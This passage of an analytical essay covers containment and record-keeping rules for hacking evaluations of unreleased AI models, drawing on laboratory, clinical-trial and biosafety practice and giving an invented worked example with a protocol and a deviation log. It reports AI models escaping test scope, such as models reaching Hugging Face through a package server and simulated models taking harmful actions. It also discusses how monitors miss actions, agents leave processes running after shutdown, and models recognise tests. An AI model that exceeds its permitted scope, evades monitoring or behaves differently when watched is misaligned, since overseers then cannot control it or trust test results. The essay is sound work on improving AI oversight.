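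Irregular has promised a white paper but does not appear to have published it by early December.

### Realism against containment

The new rules have not ended the argument over whether agents in a hacking test should have internet access. AISI and Irregular have both defended access on the grounds that real attackers use the internet. If an offline test underestimates a model's abilities, a government may conclude that the model is safer than it is.

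The argument for containment is that, without it, the evaluator gets a realistic result while other people bear the risk. Better-behaved models reduce that risk but do not remove it. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. Anthropic cautions that these rates do not predict real-world behaviour, but both are too high to justify relying on either model.

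As a compromise, Anthropic will decide case by case. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator will first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic has not defined "reliably". A monitor with a 99 percent chance of catching each harmful action, independently of the others, would still have had about a 17 percent chance of missing at least one of the 19 actions at AISI.

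The American agencies prefer, where possible, to allow connections only to a strict list of approved addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. This is safer than open access, but a model could still get out through any approved connection. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a server that was only supposed to supply software packages.

Zero Energy suggests that realism matters less for some results than for others. The two Astra models solved it offline in every completed run, so internet access could hardly have made that finding more alarming. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because it might have done better with outside tools. An evaluator could therefore test every model offline first and consider internet access only for those that fail. This would reduce the number of risky runs, but a model that fails may still be dangerous, since GPT-5.6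 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### The setup error in Zero Energy

AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, after it had made its three changes. The environment still had a fault, the misconfiguration that gave the models extra access at the start. The block on internet access and live monitoring were unlikely to reveal it, because the models were attacking the right network and doing what AISI had asked.

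Anthropic's required check would probably have missed this error too, since that check covers isolation from the outside. To catch an error like this, an engineer has to list what the model should be able to reach at the start, then log in from the model's machine and compare, which takes perhaps an hour.

The error weakens the evidence about getting in from outside, but the comparison between models is more reliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol the control model. If Sol had the same head start as the two newer models, the error can't explain why it failed and they succeeded.

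The practical advice also still holds. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Real intruders often begin with a foothold, for instance after an employee opens a malicious file, so it is worth knowing what a model can do from there.

Readers could take the error into account only because AISI disclosed that the test had begun further inside the network than planned. Thesis9 mentions this head start in its opening paragraph, along with the disabled safeguards and the absence of a security team. It concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

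AISI could repeat GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs from the intended starting point instead of waiting for the next version of the range. At the median of $168 a run, this would cost about $2,000 if the repair is simple. That seems worth doing, given how much depends on a Critical rating.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Rules for outside tests do not help with problems that arise before a developer hands over its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo notes that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of the model saved shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development.

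Apollo gives three further reasons. Some of the most serious risks may come from a developer's own use of a model long before its public release. Many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine through an API. And models may detect that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests less informative.

Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the Irregular cases support its second reason. Anthropic believed that its contractor's machines were offline, and an evaluator with access to the transcripts and network settings could have checked that belief. Such a check fits the method in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

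On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under one of them, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, or their own or their successors' alignment, during training, evaluations and internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The pilot does not focus on network settings, so it could miss a problem such as an open port at a contractor.

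*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

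Evaluators who get more access by spending months in a company's offices depend on its goodwill and get to know the people they are judging. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to limit this dependence. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should control what it publishes, apart from a time-limited process for removing sensitive details, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.

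The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because a company that dislikes a report can let a four-month pilot end and invite somebody else next time, without suing anyone or breaking a contract. The signatories also want several evaluators working at once, which would make it harder to drop one quietly because the others could publish their disagreement.

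### The White House accord

OpenAI says these agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made in September. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls that those auditors should check against are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

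None of the six companies is a third-party evaluator, so the deadlines do not apply directly to Irregular, Apollo or Trajectory Labs, or to AISI, which belongs to another government. The deadlines could still affect evaluators indirectly if the January standards treat a contractor's test environment as part of the developer's internal controls. An auditor could then ask Anthropic for proof that its partners had checked their sandboxes, and Anthropic would need to start requiring records of those checks.

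## Laboratory rules applied to an AI evaluation, and where they do not fit

An auditor examining a contractor's test environment would need rules to check it against. Several groups have proposed taking these rules from other fields, such as laboratory accreditation, clinical trials and biosafety. No well-known proposal appears to apply GLP itself to AI evaluations, though many suggestions resemble it.

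### Proposals to borrow rules

Accreditation means that an outside body confirms an organisation is competent to do a particular kind of work. The usual standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, and some computer security testers already use it. The *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, lists the accounting firm KPMG as accredited to test the security of IT products and systems.

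Newer schemes cover AI specifically. In August 2026 the security industry body CREST launched a standard and accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems, as Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. It covers AI in applications and business processes, so it seems aimed more at protecting products than at finding out what an unreleased model can attack. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* in Singapore assesses a testing firm's technical skill, finances and readiness. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

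*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal for licensed bodies that would judge whether AI systems meet set requirements. An evaluator would record its plan before testing, then document and justify every change. Its report would separate the planned tests from any it added later. An oversight body would review a random selection of evaluations, plus those with high stakes or credible complaints.

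Kalkar and colleagues also point out that a competent evaluator can apply a poor method, so they want research bodies to validate the methods separately. Evaluators would take proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do, with some disguised as ordinary work so that nobody could prepare for them.

Two other proposals resemble the rules for clinical trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies of people who use AI. It recommends that researchers define protocol violations in advance, with examples, and set rules for stopping a study. *Evaluation Cards* proposes that evaluators publicly register a protocol after developing a test but before running it, and state which deviations they will allow.

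General risk standards are less useful here. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most of those for AI predate today's general-purpose models, although some researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents, finds that such standards need more operational detail for tests of capable agents, for example on task scope, tool permissions and channels between agents. Developers seem open to adding such detail. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for guidance on general-purpose AI that extends existing testing standards instead of displacing them.

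Biosafety may be the best model for containment. A forum post, *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, draws lessons from an American advisory manual on handling dangerous microorganisms, though the post's author disclaims expertise in biosafety. GLP mainly protects data, whereas the manual aims to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment, and a hacking test has to do both.

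### A worked example: 5,000 runs in 72 hours

The following example and the people in it are invented, and it is not a published standard. It combines GLP's roles and records with the clinical-trial rules on important deviations and some checks evaluators adopted after the 2026 incidents.

A developer gives a contractor access to an unreleased model on Monday at 9 a.m. and wants results by Thursday at 9 a.m. The contractor will run 50 hacking tasks 50 times each on the new model and on its predecessor, 5,000 runs in total. It sets aside two hours for checks, eight for improving the prompts on separate practice tasks, 54 for the final runs and eight for the report. If a run lasts three hours on average, the contractor has to do about 280 runs at once.

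Laura Brandt is the evaluation director, the equivalent of GLP's study director, and signs the protocol and the report. She cannot be on duty around the clock, so for each eight-hour shift the protocol names an engineer who may stop any run without asking her.

Peter Novak is the independent checker. He works for a security firm, and the contractor hires him by the day. He reports to Brandt and to the contractor's chief executive, and he inspects the work without approving any of it.

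Joan Ellis is the developer's contact and is available by phone at night. She also signs the protocol, including the network rules, so both companies have agreed in writing whether the machines will be online.

The week before the evaluation, a security engineer from outside the team reads the draft protocol and considers how the model could harm people outside the evaluation. She can reject the plan, as an ethics committee can reject a clinical trial.

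### The protocol

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, suggests a short list for such a protocol. Evaluators should state the objective and scope, list the tools, credentials and routes out of the environment, and test those routes before the run. They should also keep the logs and decide who will pause the test and notify others. Brandt's protocol follows this list but gives more detail.

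| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the new model complete attacks that its predecessor cannot? |
| Model version | The developer's name for each version and a fingerprint of its weights. No changes before Thursday without written notice from Ellis. The same 400 short questions at the start, middle and end. |
| Safeguards | Cyber refusals and filters off for both models. |
| Network rules | One outside connection, to the developer's model service. No traffic between runs. A fresh virtual machine for each run. |
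| Scope | Instruction to the model: "Attack only the addresses listed here. Do not access any other system, even if you can reach it. If your target stops responding, use the stop command." |
| Limits | 12 hours and 20 million tokens per run. |
| Stopping rules | A reply from any other outside address ends the run and pauses all the others. A failure of the logs or the monitor also pauses all runs. Only Brandt can approve a restart. |
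| Monitoring | An alarm for outside traffic, an AI monitor that has the scope, and an engineer on duty at all hours. |
| Important deviations | Contact with an outside system, or any change to the model, safeguards, limits or number of runs. |
| Notification | Ellis within an hour. The owner of an outside system as soon as the contractor identifies it. |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file of weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the file changes, so does the code.

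Pausing 280 runs because a monitor has failed is expensive, but if they continued, the contractor would not know what the models were doing. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) similarly says testing should stop when evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately.

### The signed check

On Monday morning an engineer logs in to a machine like the ones the model will use and tests whether it is isolated. She tries to open an outside website by name and by numerical address, look up a domain name, and connect to another run's machine and to the scoring machine. All five attempts fail, as they should. She then lists everything the machine can reach and compares the list with the plan.

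She also runs the known solution to each task and tests the stop command and the emergency shutdown. She makes one forbidden connection from a spare machine without the usual block to see whether the alarm goes off. She then looks up the 50 invented company names and finds that one belongs to a real firm. Brandt signs an amendment that renames the target, and the engineer repeats the lookup.

The form records the time, command and result of each attempt, because ticks alone would prove very little. The engineer signs to confirm that she did the tests, Novak signs to confirm that he watched them, and Brandt signs to allow the runs to start.

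### The deviation record

In the completed record, a server breaks down late on Tuesday, an engineer installs a replacement, and the alarm goes off early on Wednesday.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Deviation 3, Wednesday, 02:14 |
| Protocol requirement | No outside connection except to the developer's model service |
| Event | Run 3,117 requested a list of packages from a public software server and received it |
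| Model's actions | It was looking for a scanning tool. It did not log in, upload anything or attack the server. Its instructions forbade the connection |
| Staff's actions | The duty engineer ended the run, paused all others at 02:17, and had called Brandt and Ellis by 02:40 |
| Cause | The replacement server had network rules from an older project |
| Extent | 38 runs had used the server. The network logs show outside traffic from only one of them |
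| Classification | Important, because of the contact with an outside system |
| Effect on results | The 38 runs had different conditions from the rest. Brandt excluded and repeated all of them. The report gives the scores both ways |
| Correction | Engineers removed the server and repeated the connection test on all the others. Brandt approved the restart at 04:05 |
| Corrective action | Engineers deleted the old network rules |
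| Preventive action | Every machine now tests its own connections before a run starts |
| Notification | The operator of the software server, Wednesday, 09:30 |
| Follow-up | Novak will inspect the new connection test during the next evaluation |
| Signatures | Duty engineer, Brandt |

Monday's check could not have detected this fault, because the server arrived on Tuesday. The alarm detected it within seconds of the connection, but two and a half hours after the engineer installed the server.

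If engineers must notify the operator without exception, a tired engineer does not have to decide in the middle of the night whether a request is harmless, though notifying the operator about one harmless request may seem excessive.

Brandt excludes all 38 runs, whatever their scores. If she could choose among them, she might keep the successes and drop the failures. A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, gives a hypothetical example of how easily something similar could happen under deadline pressure. A developer plans ten trials, three turn out to be invalid, and the published result covers only five, so readers have no reason to suspect that there were more.

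### The quality statement

Novak's statement goes into the final report:

> I read the protocol on Friday, watched the check on Monday, and inspected the shift logs and the handling of deviation 3 on Wednesday. I reported to the evaluation director and the chief executive on the same days. The report accounts for all 5,038 runs the contractor started. I rescored 100 runs and got the same results. On Tuesday afternoon the AI monitor failed for 40 minutes, and the runs continued even though the protocol required a pause. I did not assess whether success on these tasks predicts success against real companies.

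The sentence about the monitor is the most useful to the developer, and probably the one the contractor would most like to remove. Novak's last sentence leaves a question for Brandt to answer elsewhere in the report. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test examines and what evidence supports the result's validity. The claim might concern a model's ability, the strength of its safeguards, or a comparison between models. Brandt's test covers ability and comparison but provides no evidence about safeguards, because they were off.

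### Which of the 2026 faults these steps would have caught

| Step | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Network rules signed by both companies | Any misunderstanding between Irregular and its customers | Errors in setting up the agreed network |
| Lookup of company names | The target that shared a real company's name | A matching domain that someone registers later |
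| Connection test | Irregular's open connection, and Trajectory Labs' incomplete redirect | AISI's intended internet access, and the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used |
| Comparison of planned and actual access | The extra starting access in Zero Energy | Access that a model gains during a run |
| Test of targets and stop command | The broken stop command in Anthropic's January incident | The address conflict that the model caused in the same incident |
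| Alarm for outside traffic | Irregular's incidents, at the first outside connection | Malware that a model submits to an approved site such as GitHub |
| Deviation record | Runs that staff restart under different conditions | Anything that nobody notices |
| Quality statement | A missing supervisor, as at Trajectory Labs | A bad plan that everyone follows |

These judgements benefit from hindsight. It is easy to design a check for a fault that has already happened, but the next fault may be one that nobody's form covers.

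AISI's test would have passed most of these steps. Only a review by an outside engineer who can reject a plan might have prevented the incident, and the engineer might still have accepted AISI's reasons for allowing internet access.

The unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server is even harder to test for, because the connection test would have shown the server working as planned. Brandt's network has no such server, but her models still need to connect to the developer's service, and that software could also have an unknown flaw.

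### The model can cause the departure

GLP assumes that people carry out the protocol and that any departures from it are theirs. But an AI agent that fails can make a new plan, write itself a tool or look elsewhere for the answer, all within one run. Laboratory rats sometimes escape, as they did at IBT, but they do not look for another way to pass the test. Lu makes a similar contrast between AI agents and ordinary software, which does not normally change its strategy during a test to get a better score.

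The OECD's definitions of amendment and deviation therefore do not fit what a model does. If a model attacks the wrong server, it has not amended the protocol, and the staff may have followed the protocol exactly. This is why the record above has separate rows for the model's actions and the staff's actions. Otherwise an evaluator could blame the model for an open port, or treat the open port as the full explanation for what the model did through it.

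Containment can work despite this unpredictability because, as Lu points out, checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the model's task. Brandt's engineers can block every outside address without predicting how a model will attack a network.

Stopping a run is more complicated than stopping an experiment on rats, because a model may have started a program that continues without it, scheduled a later action, or handed work to another agent. Lu wants evaluators to list everything an agent starts, cancel all of it at shutdown, and have an independent verifier confirm that nothing is still running. Brandt's record would be better with a row for this. Lu also warns that shutdown may not undo changes an agent has made to someone else's system.

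Evaluators may sometimes want to let a departure from protocol continue, whereas a laboratory would rarely have a reason to. If a model escapes from an inner sandbox but remains inside an outer one, Lu would let evaluators watch what it does next, because this is valuable evidence. The protocol has to specify in advance which departures staff may watch, so that the decision doesn't depend on the curiosity of the engineer on duty.

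### The model may recognise a test

Unlike a rat in a toxicology study, a model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Even perfect records of the test would not show how it would have behaved if it had not known.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR's confidence was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, a kind of evidence that evaluators of an unreleased model do not have.

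Searching the transcripts for remarks about tests is only a partial check on whether the model recognised the test. In its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report such remarks alongside the results, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

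Some safety measures could make a model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. For example, an instruction to attack only listed addresses is a strong hint that the model is in an exercise. Evaluators should give the instruction anyway, because without it the model might attack systems belonging to people outside the evaluation. Lu suggests not showing the model the monitor's findings, which at least avoids giving it another hint.

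### The evaluator may not know which model it is testing

A GLP laboratory can analyse the drug it receives and keep a reserve sample, but Brandt's team sends text to the developer's service and gets text back. The fingerprint in her protocol comes from Ellis, and the contractor can't check it without access to the weights. A developer could switch versions by mistake, for instance during an overnight service update.

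The 400 repeated questions are a partial solution. Suppose the model normally answers 70 percent correctly and a faulty update reduces this to 60 percent. With 20 questions, the drop would look like ordinary variation, but 400 would probably reveal it. The questions would not reveal a change that affected only hacking ability, or show that the developer later released the same version Brandt tested. Published scores do not help either, because an unreleased model usually has none.

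A recent test of Google's Gemini points to a technical solution. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditing organisation AVERI sent encrypted prompts into a protected part of Google's computers, which also held the encrypted model weights. Hardware attestation, a way for a chip to prove which code it is running, let both sides approve the code beforehand. AVERI ran the test without seeing the weights or revealing its questions to Google.

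The same method could in principle confirm a fingerprint of the weights, which would show whether the model had changed during the test. The developer would still have to prove that it released the same weights. A hacking test would also be harder to run this way than a set of prompts, because the model has to exchange thousands of messages with machines outside the protected area.

Even a verified version soon goes out of date. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and conditions tested, and they want evaluators to reassess the model after an update. This is the right principle, but developers release models so often that evaluators would need a quick way to decide which updates matter.

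### Prompts change during the work

A toxicologist who kept raising or lowering the dose to get a stronger effect would ruin the study, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to try different prompts, because the first one may be poor. If every new wording needed a signed amendment, Brandt would spend much of her eight hours of tuning collecting signatures.

The simplest solution is to separate tuning from the final runs. During tuning, staff can change prompts freely as long as they log each change, the reason and the effect. Brandt then fixes the prompts and settings before the final runs, and later changes need an amendment. If someone thinks of a much better prompt after that, the team can try it in extra runs and report those separately, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for exploratory tests. Ignoring the better prompt would keep the study simpler, but the team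 might miss a dangerous ability.

The American GLP rules similarly exclude early exploratory work. But a model can break into a stranger's computer as easily during a practice run as during a final one, so containment rules have to apply from the first practice run, even though the stricter rules for data can start later.

### Who pays and who inspects

Kalkar and colleagues compare today's arrangement, in which developers choose and often pay their evaluators, to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, and that a separate administrator choose the evaluators.

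Companies pay for both AI evaluations and contract laboratory tests. The difference is that a GLP laboratory has to answer to government inspectors, whereas no inspector would look for the record of deviation 3 if Brandt deleted it.

American states are beginning to fill this gap, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official designation as verifiers, but developers do not have to use them. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. The laws in their overview mostly concern who may assess AI companies and which risks the assessors examine. Kalkar and colleagues mention no rules on containing the tests.

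Choosing evaluators through a fund would also have to be quick, because a developer whose model is ready would not wait a month for an administrator to pick an evaluator. The administrator could assign evaluators to developers for a year at a time, which would also make it harder for a developer to drop one after a bad report.

### Transcripts are better raw data than most laboratories have

AI evaluations could be easier to check afterwards than GLP laboratory studies. When a technician writes down a rat's weight, nobody can later check how she held the animal or whether she misread the scale. A transcript of an AI evaluation can contain every command and reply, in order and timestamped. Software can search all 5,038 of Brandt's transcripts for outside addresses, whereas a laboratory inspector usually sees only a small part of the work.

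An evaluator can also restart a run from the middle with one thing changed, as Anthropic did when it investigated its incidents, whereas a toxicologist can't return a rat to an earlier point in a study and try a different dose.

This advantage depends on record-keeping. If the scaffold condenses the earlier part of a long run, the contractor must also save the original text. The transcripts and network logs should be on a separate append-only system, so that neither Brandt's staff nor the models can edit them. The evaluator also needs continued access to the model version, because nobody can replay a run on a model that the developer has withdrawn.

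### Would the rules cost too much?

Small evaluators have good reason to worry about how much staff time compliance would take. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of the leading models. If many of them spent their time on forms, they would run fewer tests.

A rough estimate suggests that the quality work in the worked example is affordable for a large test. The protocol might take 10 hours, Monday's check 6, the duty engineers 72, Novak's inspections 16 and the deviation records 6, for a total of 110 hours. At $100 an hour, this comes to $11,000. If the models cost about $11 an hour to run, roughly the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 15,000 hours of runs would cost $165,000. The quality work would then add about 7 percent to that cost.

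That comparison is less comforting for a non-profit that gets free access to the model and pays its own staff. The developer could reasonably pay for the duty engineers, since they work at night to meet its deadline.

The rules can also be lighter for smaller organisations and safer tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a small evaluator could meet its quality requirements with detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest, without a compliance team. According to OECD's *Frequently asked questions good laboratory practice*, whether one person may combine other roles under GLP depends on the workload and conflicts of interest. A team of three that gives a model multiple-choice questions needs a protocol and good logs, but does not need staff to monitor the test overnight.

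A small team that runs hacking agents with the safeguards off should not be excused from the connection test for lack of money, because its sandbox can fail as badly as a large company's. If it can't afford basic containment, it should run a safer test or use someone else's environment.

Sharing environments would reduce the cost for everyone. Lu proposes that teams reuse infrastructure and the evidence that its controls work, and check only what differs in their own test. This approach has the same weakness as GLP's general plans for short studies, and Irregular's customers have already experienced a version of that weakness.

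### Would the rules reward paperwork?

The other objection is that evaluators would learn to produce good paperwork instead of good tests. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation could become a streamlined checklist without scientific rigour, and the dispute over GLP and validity supports this concern.

Forms can reduce the problem by requiring results that are tedious to fake. For example, a form can require a list of attempted connections with times and error messages instead of "Network isolated: yes", which takes a second to write whether or not it is true. The list takes longer to invent, and Novak can compare it with the network logs.

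A better answer is to test the checks, and Kalkar and colleagues' hidden proficiency tests could work well for this. Someone from outside could secretly open a port in a practice environment, shut down a target or double one run's token budget, then see whether the contractor's staff find and record the fault. A contractor that found every fault would deserve more trust than one that missed most of them, even if its forms were messier.
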